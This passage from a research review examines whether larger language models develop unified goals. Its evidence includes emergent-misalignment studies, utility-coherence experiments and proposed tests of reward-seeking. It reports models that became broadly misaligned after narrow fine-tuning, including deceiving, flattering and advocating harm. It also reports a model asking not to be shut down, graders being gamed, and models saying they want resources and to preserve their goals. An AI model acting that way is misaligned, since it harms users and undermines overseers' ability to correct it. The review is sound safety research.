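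When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable as the collection grew. Models of images and text seem to agree on broad categories but organize the details differently. In a collection of a million pictures, better language models matched vision models more closely at the 1% setting, but this trend disappeared when the researchers used only ten neighbours. Recent language models also did not continue the original trend when the researchers measured ability with reasoning tests.

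These corrections weaken the claim that scale leads all networks to one representation. They are weaker evidence about sharing between tasks, because a language model could unify everything it has learned in a representation unlike any vision model's.

### Features shared between languages

Researchers can study sharing within one model by counting the features that two tasks have in common. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, uses to produce its answers. In a summary of the research, the model's developer, Anthropic, describes asking it for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Each time, the same features for smallness and for opposites became active and activated a concept of largeness, which the model then translated into the language of the question.

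Anthropic also reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. One way to calculate such a proportion is to take a passage and its translation, count the features active in both, and divide by the number active in at least one. If 60 features are active in both and 300 in at least one, the proportion is 0.2.

If a larger model only added separate features for each language, it would have the same number of shared features in a larger total, so the proportion shared would fall. The proportion doubled instead, which is evidence that size can increase sharing and not just make room for more features.

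But this compares only two models, which may differ in more than size. The smaller model may also be poor at some of the languages. If it can barely process a Chinese passage, few of the features that represent the passage's meaning in English will activate, whether or not the model tends to store languages separately. Better Chinese ability could then raise the proportion of shared features without any change in compression pressure.

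Smaller models do share features between languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examines a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It finds some features specific to one language and others shared by 9 to 15 languages, with the shared features concentrated in the early and middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varies the proportion of English in the training data and finds that shared representations form even when no language dominates. A network can therefore develop these representations without representing every other language as a translation of English.

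### Which training examples influence an answer

Researchers can also look for shared structure by asking which training examples affect a given answer. If training on a story about a stranded sailor makes a model more likely to give a certain answer about robots, the story and the answer must use some of the same parameters. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic estimated such effects in language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

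Retraining a large model without each example would be far too expensive, so they used an approximation called an influence function. For a training example $z$ and an answer $a$, it is roughly

$$I(z,a)\approx \nabla_\theta\log p(a)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\log p(z).$$

The first term is the change in the parameters that would make the answer more likely, and the last is the change that would make the training example more likely. $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, which determines how far one extra example could move the parameters. The influence is large when learning the example would move the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

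One test used a conversation in which an AI system asks a person not to shut it down. For the smallest model, the most influential training examples tended to share short phrases with the conversation and little else. For the largest, they were more often about related themes, such as survival or AI systems with humanlike emotions. Grosse and colleagues also translated some of their test questions into Korean and Turkish, and the influence of English training examples on these questions grew with model size.

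This is some of the best evidence that larger models share more, because it covers several sizes and two kinds of sharing. Anthropic's later finding about languages agrees with it, despite using a completely different method. But the sharing was limited. When the researchers reversed the order of the key phrases in a training example, the example lost most of its influence, even in a large model. If the model had represented the fact in a fully general way, the example should have helped in either order.

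The shutdown test isn't evidence that the model wanted to survive. The influential examples included similar behaviour by fictional characters, so the model may have been imitating a familiar type of character. The increase in abstraction shows that it drew on a wider range of stories to do so.

### Evidence that models use many narrow parts

Arithmetic is a good place to look for a single general method, because a short one exists. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues found that language models answer simple arithmetic questions using what they called a bag of heuristics. Individual units in the network respond to simple patterns. One might become active when the answer is between 150 and 180 and make all those answers more likely, while another does the same for answers that end in 8. Each unit is too crude to solve the problem alone, but many of them together can pick out the right number.

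The models had about 6 billion to 70 billion parameters, more than enough for the addition method taught in school. This fits Vendrov's expectation that networks will learn heuristics. Many heuristics can run at once, whereas the school method carries digits one column at a time.

The heuristics still generalize across sums. A unit that detects answers ending in 8 is useful for thousands of them, so the network compresses arithmetic without reducing it to one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues examined models of different sizes, but they aimed to explain the mechanism, not to test whether larger models use fewer or more general heuristics. Their result shows that a network with ample capacity can keep many heuristics, but not that the extra capacity caused it to do so.

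Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that scaling in general works by adding separate pieces of knowledge and skill. They assume that a network learns the most frequently used pieces first. If the $k$-th most common piece is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, then after learning the first $n$ pieces, a network still lacks what it needs in a fraction of cases proportional to

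$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

If each piece takes about the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the network's size, $N$, and the avoidable loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This has the same form as the size term in the Chinchilla formula. With $\alpha=0.35$, a network ten times as large would learn ten times as many pieces and have less than half the avoidable loss.

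Michaud and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on a large set of artificial tasks. Each task was to determine whether a different group of bits contained an odd number of ones. Larger networks learned more of the tasks, starting with the most common. They also examined open language models of several sizes and found that the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at a certain size, as if the larger models had learned something the smaller ones had not.

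The artificial tasks had almost no structure in common, so the experiment couldn't have produced a shared solution. The language-model results are more relevant, but total loss could also decline smoothly for other reasons, such as features overlapping less as networks get wider. The theory also allows for general pieces. A planner used in thousands of tasks would be near the top of the list, so a fairly small network would learn it if it had room. Larger networks would then add rarer pieces around it. On this account, greater size wouldn't weaken the shared planner, but the planner would occupy a smaller fraction of the network.

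Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that a network can produce exactly the right output from a badly organized representation. They studied tiny networks that draw a picture by computing the colour at each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They trained others with gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

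The evolved networks tended to have parts that matched meaningful features of a picture. In one that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open or close the mouth and leave the rest intact. Changing a weight in the network trained by gradient descent usually distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call this network's representation fractured and entangled, because it represents related things separately and mixes unrelated things.

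Both kinds of network in the main comparison had the same architecture, so size can't explain the difference between them, and the comparison can't show whether a larger network would be less fractured. Each network learned a single picture, which put little pressure on gradient descent to find reusable parts. Training history may matter as much as network size, since Picbreeder visitors were exploring many pictures and not aiming for that particular skull.

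### Why a shared pathway can learn faster

Networks can come to share structure between tasks even without limited room or a preference for simplicity, the two reasons given so far. In 2022, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen analysed simplified networks in which switches turn different pathways on or off for each input, and showed that learning works like a race between the pathways. A pathway that serves many tasks receives corrections from all of them, so it tends to learn before pathways that serve only one. Once it produces the right answers, no error is left to train the others.

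A small invented model shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose there are $T$ equally common tasks and all need the same output, 1. Each task can use a shared pathway with two weights, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and a private pathway with two weights of its own. The output on task $t$ is

$$u_1u_2+v_{t1}v_{t2}.$$

Training updates the shared weights on every example, but updates a task's private weights on only one example in $T$, where $T$ is the number of tasks. If all the weights start out equal, the private weights grow by a factor of only $G^{1/T}$ while the shared weights grow by a factor of $G$. With ten tasks and starting weights of 0.01, the shared weights grow about 100-fold before the output reaches 1, while the private weights grow about 1.6-fold. The private pathway then supplies only 0.025% of the output, even though it could have learned the whole task.

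This explains how a network can have room for separate solutions and still not use them. It also fits the results on languages, since every language trains the features they all share. Saxe and colleagues studied how the connections between pathways affect learning. They did not study the effect of the number of parameters, but the invented model can be extended to include size.

Suppose a wider network has 100 copies of every pathway, shared and private, and adds up their outputs. If the weights still start at 0.01, the combined output begins closer to the right answer, so the shared pathways have less time to outgrow the private ones. The private pathways end up supplying 1.6% of the output instead of 0.025%. With 2,500 copies, they supply 28%. But if developers divide the starting weights by the square root of the number of copies, the private share stays at 0.025% at every width. The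 advantage of a shared pathway can therefore weaken with size or remain the same, depending on how developers scale the starting weights. That choice also determines whether a wide network learns new features at all.

The model favours sharing by design, because all the tasks need the same thing. When tasks only partly agree, the shared pathway learns what they have in common, and the private pathways learn the rest. Knowledge of grammar or a general planner could gain a large advantage from sharing, since nearly every task would correct it in the same direction. A shared goal would gain as much only if pursuing it earned a high reward in nearly every task. If half the graders reward honesty and the other half reward flattery, their corrections to a shared tendency towards honesty would largely cancel, and separate tendencies for the two groups of tasks would be learned faster.

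## Accounting for what fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add

A language model doesn't have enough capacity to store everything in its pretraining text, but it has far more than it needs for the small amount of information that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning supply.

### How much a reward can teach

When a grader marks an answer right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit of information, however many pages of working came before the answer. John Schulman and colleagues based an estimate on this in 2025, in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company. They considered policy-gradient methods, a common type of reinforcement learning for language models. After each scored attempt, called an episode, the update to the parameters is

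$$G=A\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the text of the attempt and $A$, the advantage, is how much better its reward was than expected. The gradient depends only on the model and the attempt, so anything the update reveals about what the grader wants has to come through $A$. If $A$ can take $B$ distinguishable values, that is at most $\log_2 B$ bits per episode, whatever the size of the model.

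Each pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, so one million episodes supply at most one million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 28.8 billion bits, or 28,800 times as much. At the lowest published estimate, 0.5 bits per parameter, it can still store 4,000 times as much as the episodes supply. The episodes usually supply less than one million bits because predictable results carry less information. If the model passes 90% of its attempts, each result carries about 0.47 bits on average, compared with about 0.08 if it passes 99% and none if it always fails.

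Real training runs give similar ratios. Schulman and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, went through 5.3 million episodes. Its 671 billion parameters could store about 450,000 bits per episode. In pretraining, by contrast, even DeepSeek-V4-Pro could store less than 0.2 bits per token.

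Pretraining has already filled much of this storage, so new behaviour may displace some of what the model has learned. But storing a million bits takes only about 278,000 parameters, and the Chinchilla formula predicts that giving up that many would raise an 8-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.000002 nats per token, so lack of room can't force goals to merge at this stage.

Fine-tuning on written examples supplies more information than reinforcement learning. Schulman and colleagues estimate the loss on typical language-model data at about one bit per token, so a dataset of 100 million tokens contains up to 100 million bits, or 0.35% of the 8-billion-parameter model's storage. They warn that the figure of one bit per episode for reinforcement learning may hold only for policy-gradient methods, since an agent that learns to predict its surroundings could get much more from each episode.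 The bound limits how much information an update carries about the reward, not how much the weights change. The gradient has billions of components, and many of the changes may be due to chance in which attempts the model sampled.

Scarce feedback could itself create pressure to compress. In the invented example, a thousand separate rules take 2,000 bits each. A million episodes divided among the thousand tasks supply at most 1,000 bits per task, which is too few to specify the rules from scratch, however large the model is. Together, the episodes supply up to a million bits, which could be enough to specify the shared solution, since it takes only 250,000.

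Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, however, start from a pretrained model. If that model already has the relevant concepts and skills, specifying a target for each task may take 50 bits or fewer. A thousand targets would then take at most 50,000 bits, which the reward can easily supply. In that case, any pressure toward a shared goal has to come from which behaviour is easiest to reach by changing the pretrained model.

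### How small the changes can be

Researchers first measured this with models that are now very old. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, replaced ordinary fine-tuning with

$$\theta=\theta_0+P(z),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, $z$ is a short list of $d$ trainable numbers, and $P$ is a fixed random map that spreads those numbers over all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. To recognize paraphrases, RoBERTa-Base, with about 125 million parameters, needed 896 numbers. RoBERTa-Large, with about 355 million, needed 207.

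Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret $d$ as the description length of a task given what the model already knows. They found the same decline with size across many families of models, although those models also differed in how they were trained. However, with a simpler map that ignored the division into layers, BERT-Large needed more numbers than BERT-Base for the paraphrase task (2,493 against 1,861). The intrinsic dimension of a single model also fell as its pretraining continued, so size wasn't the only cause of the decline.

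Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is now a common way to limit an update. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices. At rank one, the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In an 8-billion-parameter model, rank-one updates to every matrix take about 3 million numbers, and Thinking Machines found that they matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths. With larger supervised datasets, low-rank updates did worse than full fine-tuning, as expected from the count of bits.

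Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the number much further. Their update is

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Bigr)V^{\top},$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions already present in $W$, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and only the numbers $v_i$ change in training. Many layers can share the same $v_i$. With 13 of these numbers, at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 208 bits.

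They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way with reinforcement learning on hard maths problems. Its average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when they trained every parameter, so training just 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of that gain. Their best-known result, 91% on a set of school word problems, is harder to interpret because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The gain could be 15 points or fewer than four.

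Larger Qwen models needed fewer numbers to reach 95% of peak performance. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got only 29% of its possible gain on the six benchmarks from 16 numbers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's developers had included similar problems in pretraining. The experiments covered only maths.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes larger changes than these. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had stayed effectively the same. The changed weights were spread through almost every matrix, and the updates had nearly full rank. They were therefore far from rank-one, even though a rank-one update might have worked as well.

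In one model family, further training changed 18.6% of the weights in the 8-billion-parameter model and 4.8% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model still had more changed weights, about 3.4 billion against 1.5 billion. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Developers often use a lower learning rate for larger models, so more of the larger model's changes could have been too small to count.

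The experiments suggest that the fraction of weights changed by training depends mainly on how closely the training examples resemble the model's own output. Supervised training on the model's own successful answers changed 9% of the weights, while training on unfamiliar answers changed about 93%. A small fraction of changed weights is therefore not a sign that the model has learned something simple.

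### What a small update can contain

The 13-number update takes up only 26 bytes, too few to hold a method for solving word problems, so it must be activating abilities that the model already had. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge is already in the weights and that training mainly changes the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. During pretraining, the model uses an ability such as step-by-step reasoning on many kinds of text, so an update that activates it will probably affect many tasks.

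Mukherjee and colleagues also found signs of reuse when they trained a model on two datasets, one of them maths problems. The two runs changed the same weights about 1.8 times as often as chance would predict. This could mean that both datasets drew on the same abilities, but it could also be an effect of rounding. The weights were stored with only two or three significant digits, so a small change to a large weight could be rounded away whatever the task, and the same weights would then appear unchanged in both runs.

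A small update can also activate a narrow rule. For example, an update could make a model give careless advice by pointing to its concept of carelessness, which would take 50 bits by the earlier estimate. Limiting this to medical questions would take a second pointer, to the concept of medicine, for a total of 100 bits. Both changes would fit in 208 bits, so the small size of an update can't show whether the model has learned the general change or the narrow one.

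Larger models need smaller updates, but that doesn't imply that fine-tuning will favor general changes in them. A larger model may have a clearer concept of carelessness, which makes the general change easier, but it may also have a clearer concept of medicine, which makes the exception easier. The effect of size depends on how it changes the gap in difficulty between the two, which measurements of the smallest sufficient update don't show.

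### General and narrow solutions in emergent misalignment

The closest direct test comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When they asked it about other subjects, it sometimes gave dangerous advice or argued that humanity should be eradicated. About 20% of its answers to eight questions chosen to display the effect were misaligned, as were about 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

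Nothing in the insecure-code training data rewarded broader misalignment. A rule that applied only to code would have fitted the examples, and the model had ample capacity to learn one. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and that model showed broader misalignment only when the trigger was present. Fine-tuning can therefore limit a broad change to a narrow condition when the data contain examples both with and without that condition.

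Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why fine-tuning usually produces the general solution. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which normally makes the models misaligned on other subjects too. To get a narrow solution, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, so gradient descent can reach the narrow solution when this penalty is added.

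The researchers then compared the two solutions. For a given weight norm, the general solution had a lower loss on the bad medical advice, which makes it more efficient in the sense that Varma and colleagues used to explain grokking. It was also more stable, because its loss rose less when the researchers disturbed the weights. When they removed the penalty and kept training the narrow model, it drifted toward general misalignment.

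This is good evidence that fine-tuning can favour a general disposition over a narrow rule, even when the narrow rule would be enough and there is ample room for it. The advantage seems to come from pretraining, which gave the model a direction in its internal representations that makes it behave badly in general. It doesn't show whether that advantage grows with model size. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison in several models from one family and measuring the difference in loss at the same norm.

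*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some independent support to the idea that training rarely finds the narrow solution without a penalty to guide it. In most of its experiments, broad misalignment rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell, and changing the learning schedule did not lead to a clearly different solution that avoided the misalignment. The experiments couldn't determine whether the different schedules had led to the same solution or to several misaligned ones.

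The order in which models learn complicates this picture. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained models on insecure code and saved them every few steps. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the researchers could detect any broader change. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of 40 steps in one run. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned its task.

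The narrow skill appears first, which is surprising if the general solution is easier to learn. The general solution may be more efficient but slower to develop, like the general method in grokking. Or the broad change may start early but remain too small to detect. Both explanations are consistent with a result from GPT-4o. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate to 3% of its default, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task but lost 76.5% of the misalignment.

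Training on reckless medical advice eliminated the gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned. Misalignment appeared early, and no saved model had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. But the misalignment test covered harm and human safety, which bad medical advice affects directly, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself. Truthfulness usually declined much later.

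### How the effect varies with model size

Emergent misalignment doesn't require a large model. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and also with a single rank-one update. Some very small models must therefore already have a general disposition that fine-tuning can activate.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect grew with size. They compared GPT-4o with 12 open models of 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and measured how much worse each model behaved after training on insecure code than on secure code. The correlation between this difference and size was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. With code, only two open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs.

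The correlation for code depends heavily on the few models above 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Models that behaved better at the start also tended to deteriorate more. One 20-billion-parameter model behaved better after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation with size among eight models. They trained each model on 13 datasets and tested it for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out questions from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

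$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the fraction of scored answers that showed the behaviour. A value of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The table gives each model's average.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.220 |
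| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Tripling the size of Gemma 3 made almost no difference, and the larger Qwen3 model changed less than the smaller one. Some of the variation may have little to do with the models' dispositions. Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so it may have given some bad answers because it had become less capable. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA update reached the attention machinery in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each model was also trained only once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw some models become misaligned in one run and not in another.

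Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 200 billion parameters, so their results don't contradict a sharp increase above that size. Other studies of models below that size disagree with one another. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a study by Dickson of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were less misaligned, but the trend was not statistically significant. Chua and colleagues found misalignment of about 42% in Qwen3-32B after training on medical data, compared with 0% to 9% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on insecure code had no such effect on the 32-billion-parameter model.

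A different kind of training produced a much more regular trend. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training Qwen3 models repeatedly on their own outputs, using the word "Excellent" as a fixed cue. Misalignment on harmful requests fell in the smallest model, and the change became more positive with each increase in model size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. But the smaller models complied with more harmful requests before this training, so they had less room to get worse. The paper also links the trend to larger models' greater ability to use information in the prompt, which this method exploits. Neither explanation requires larger models to have a stronger preference for general solutions.

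Differences in how much the models learned in training could also explain a relation between size and misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained their models for one pass through the data, as did Domingues and colleagues, rather than until the models reached the same loss. Misalignment tends to rise as the loss falls, so if larger models fit the bad examples better in that one pass, they would become more misaligned even if size had no effect on the choice between general and narrow solutions. Comparing models at equal loss would remove this problem.

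### Whether the broad change is one goal

Some researchers explain emergent misalignment by proposing that later training strengthens a misaligned persona, a type of character the model learned to represent in pretraining. A persona can affect many tasks without giving them a common goal. A model playing a reckless character might recommend a dangerous medicine and a ruinous investment without using either recommendation to pursue a goal.

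Fine-tuned models with the same overall misalignment rate can misbehave in different ways, which suggests that fine-tuning does not always activate the same disposition to the same degree in every domain. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often in deception. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but still increased discrimination by 0.18.

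Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that general misalignment and declining truthfulness often occurred separately. Only five of the 15 cases with either problem had both. An aim such as causing harm could still produce uneven results, because some tests give it more opportunity to show. But the broad change seems to consist of several partly independent tendencies, at least when it is mild. The models with the highest misalignment rates had more similar profiles, though most of their behaviours also had less room to differ.

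## Testing whether larger models have more unified motives

Emergent misalignment shows that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on many others, but it does not show whether the model has acquired a single goal or whether larger models are more likely to acquire one. To test this, researchers need to compare models of different sizes in situations where a single goal would lead to different actions than a set of separate rules would.

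### What a direct test needs

To test whether larger models are more likely to seek high scores as a goal shared across tasks, researchers could take several sizes of one model family, all with the same earlier training, and train each on tasks whose graders have different flaws. One grader might accept software with the test answers written into it, another might give extra marks for long essays, and a third might favour flattery. A model could learn a separate trick for each grader, or learn to work out what each grader rewards and supply it. The two approaches would score equally well in training.

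The researchers would then give the models new tasks, with documents that reveal flaws the old tricks don't exploit. A model that has learned only the three tricks has no reason to use the new flaws, but a model that seeks high scores does.

Researchers would also have to control for ability, because a small model might seek high scores and still fail to notice a flaw in the grader. Suppose that, when asked, the small model can explain the grader's flaw in 50 of 100 new tasks and the large model can in 90. If the small model exploits 40 flaws and the large one exploits 72, each exploits 80% of the flaws it can explain, so the large model's higher total is no sign that size has changed its motives.

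Brown and Young's maze experiment controlled for skill and used new situations that distinguished between goals, but it didn't vary network size. Studies of emergent misalignment have included several sizes, but many compare models from different families. An incident involving a single frontier model can't show a trend with size, because it doesn't include a smaller model with the same training for comparison.

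### Consistent choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences are consistent with one another. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel any preference for one letter.

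They summarized the answers with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model values it. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome $x$ has an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divide the difference in averages by the combined spread:

$$z=\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

The model should choose $x$ with the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. For example, if the average for $x$ is 1 higher and each variance is 0.5, $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent if one set of utilities predicts its choices well.

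The results cover 18 open models, which have between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and 5 proprietary ones. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, made choices that a utility function predicted more accurately. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ but $z$ to $x$. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of sets of three options, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

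These trends are based on the models' test scores, not their parameter counts, and the models came from several developers and generations. They include seven sizes of Qwen2.5, so researchers could repeat the analysis within that family.

Better understanding could also produce much of the decline in cycles. Suppose that a model has a perfectly consistent ranking but each of its answers goes against it with probability $e$. A cycle appears if only the comparison between the best and worst of three outcomes goes wrong, or if only that comparison goes right. The total probability is

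$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e).$$

If a small model understands 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, $e$ is 0.2 and 16% of triples form cycles. If a large model with the same ranking understands 98%, $e$ is 0.01 and about 1% form cycles. The larger model's choices would fit a utility function much better even though its preferences were no more unified.

### Why a consistent ranking needn't come from one goal

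The fitted function uses an average and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, or 1,000 numbers in total. It can describe any consistent ranking, including one that follows no principle. The compression argument predicts that a model's values have a short description, but a good fit doesn't show that they do.

The result gives some support to the idea of a shared evaluation. A rule for preferring more money and another for preferring to save more lives don't determine how much money is worth a life. To choose consistently between the two, a model needs some way to compare them on a common scale. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the utilities from a model's internal representations, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

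But the model could have learned that scale without being motivated by it. The training text contains a lot of information about what people value, and a larger model may be better at predicting how a typical assistant would rank two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models were also more similar to one another, and they suspect that overlapping pretraining data caused this.

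### Whether the format creates the preferences

Some choices depended on the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" is a learned way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders improved the fit in many models.

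That explanation fits the car example well, because the model's answer changed sensibly with the amount of money. It is less certain for a weak model that might answer "A" because it hasn't understood the options. Averaging would make both cases look like indifference. Order effects became rarer in larger models, so some of their greater decisiveness could come from following the format better.

Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and added long passages of unrelated software text, to see whether the rankings changed. The rankings stayed very similar, but these checks used only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so they don't show whether the rankings of much smaller models are equally stable.

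The paper claimed that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the pattern of national preferences did not replicate when they added an option for indifference. A forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference, because a model that chooses one country every time will appear to value it much more. In a separate test on survey questions, Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of words often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

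These findings make particular exchange rates hard to trust. They are weaker evidence against the trend in coherence, because Khan and colleagues didn't test whether that trend disappears when models can express indifference.

### Whether models act on what they say they prefer

If these rankings reflect goals, a model should work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The researchers first fitted utilities to the models' choices between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit. The researchers then asked each model to write a competition entry, which was an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular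 outcome if the entry won.

Each comparison paired work the model did for a promised outcome in the top third of its own ranking with work it did for one in the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes. The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so there was no clear effect.

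The models could do better work, since adding an instruction to make the greatest possible effort produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. When the promised outcome was harmful, the work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work with no promised outcome, so the models weren't ignoring the promises altogether. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that training had probably taught models to avoid, so this effect may come from a specific aversion rather than a general ranking of outcomes.

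This is good evidence that a coherent ranking can have little effect on how well a model works. It doesn't show that the ranking never affects behaviour, since a model might use it when choosing between actions and still write every essay equally well. The study also wasn't designed to compare model sizes. One of its models, Qwen3.5-9B, has only 9 billion parameters, and its choices, at 93.6%, were nearly as predictable as the average.

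*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choices more consequential by giving 20 models pairs of tasks and requiring each model to do the task it chose. The tasks included questions from the website Quora and professional assignments in fields such as health care and real estate. Models with higher scores on an index of general ability had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, which supports the earlier trend. The models came from ten providers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size either.

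The preferences looked like a mixture of several separate attractions and aversions. Wang and colleagues measured their strength in Elo points, as in chess ratings. Questions that gave a model more opportunity to be helpful had an advantage of 204 points, so a model would choose them about 76% of the time if everything else was equal. Questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome had a disadvantage of 310 points, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question over them about 86% of the time. Obscene questions had an even larger disadvantage. A model can rank questions consistently because it always weighs these attractions and aversions in the same way.

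One preference did apply across several unlike tasks, and it was stronger in more capable models. When the models could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, they chose the shorter one more often if the job was tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This could be a broad motive to avoid tedious work. Alternatively, more capable models might have learned from training to expect more mistakes in long, repetitive answers.

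*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty predict its later actions substantially better than its stated preferences do. It treats these preferences as task-specific, so its results don't require the model to have a goal that applies to all tasks.

### What larger models say about their goals

Researchers have also asked models directly about goals that would worry developers. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used language models to write large sets of such questions and reported that larger models more often expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. These were statements about imagined situations, and a model can make them without acting on them.

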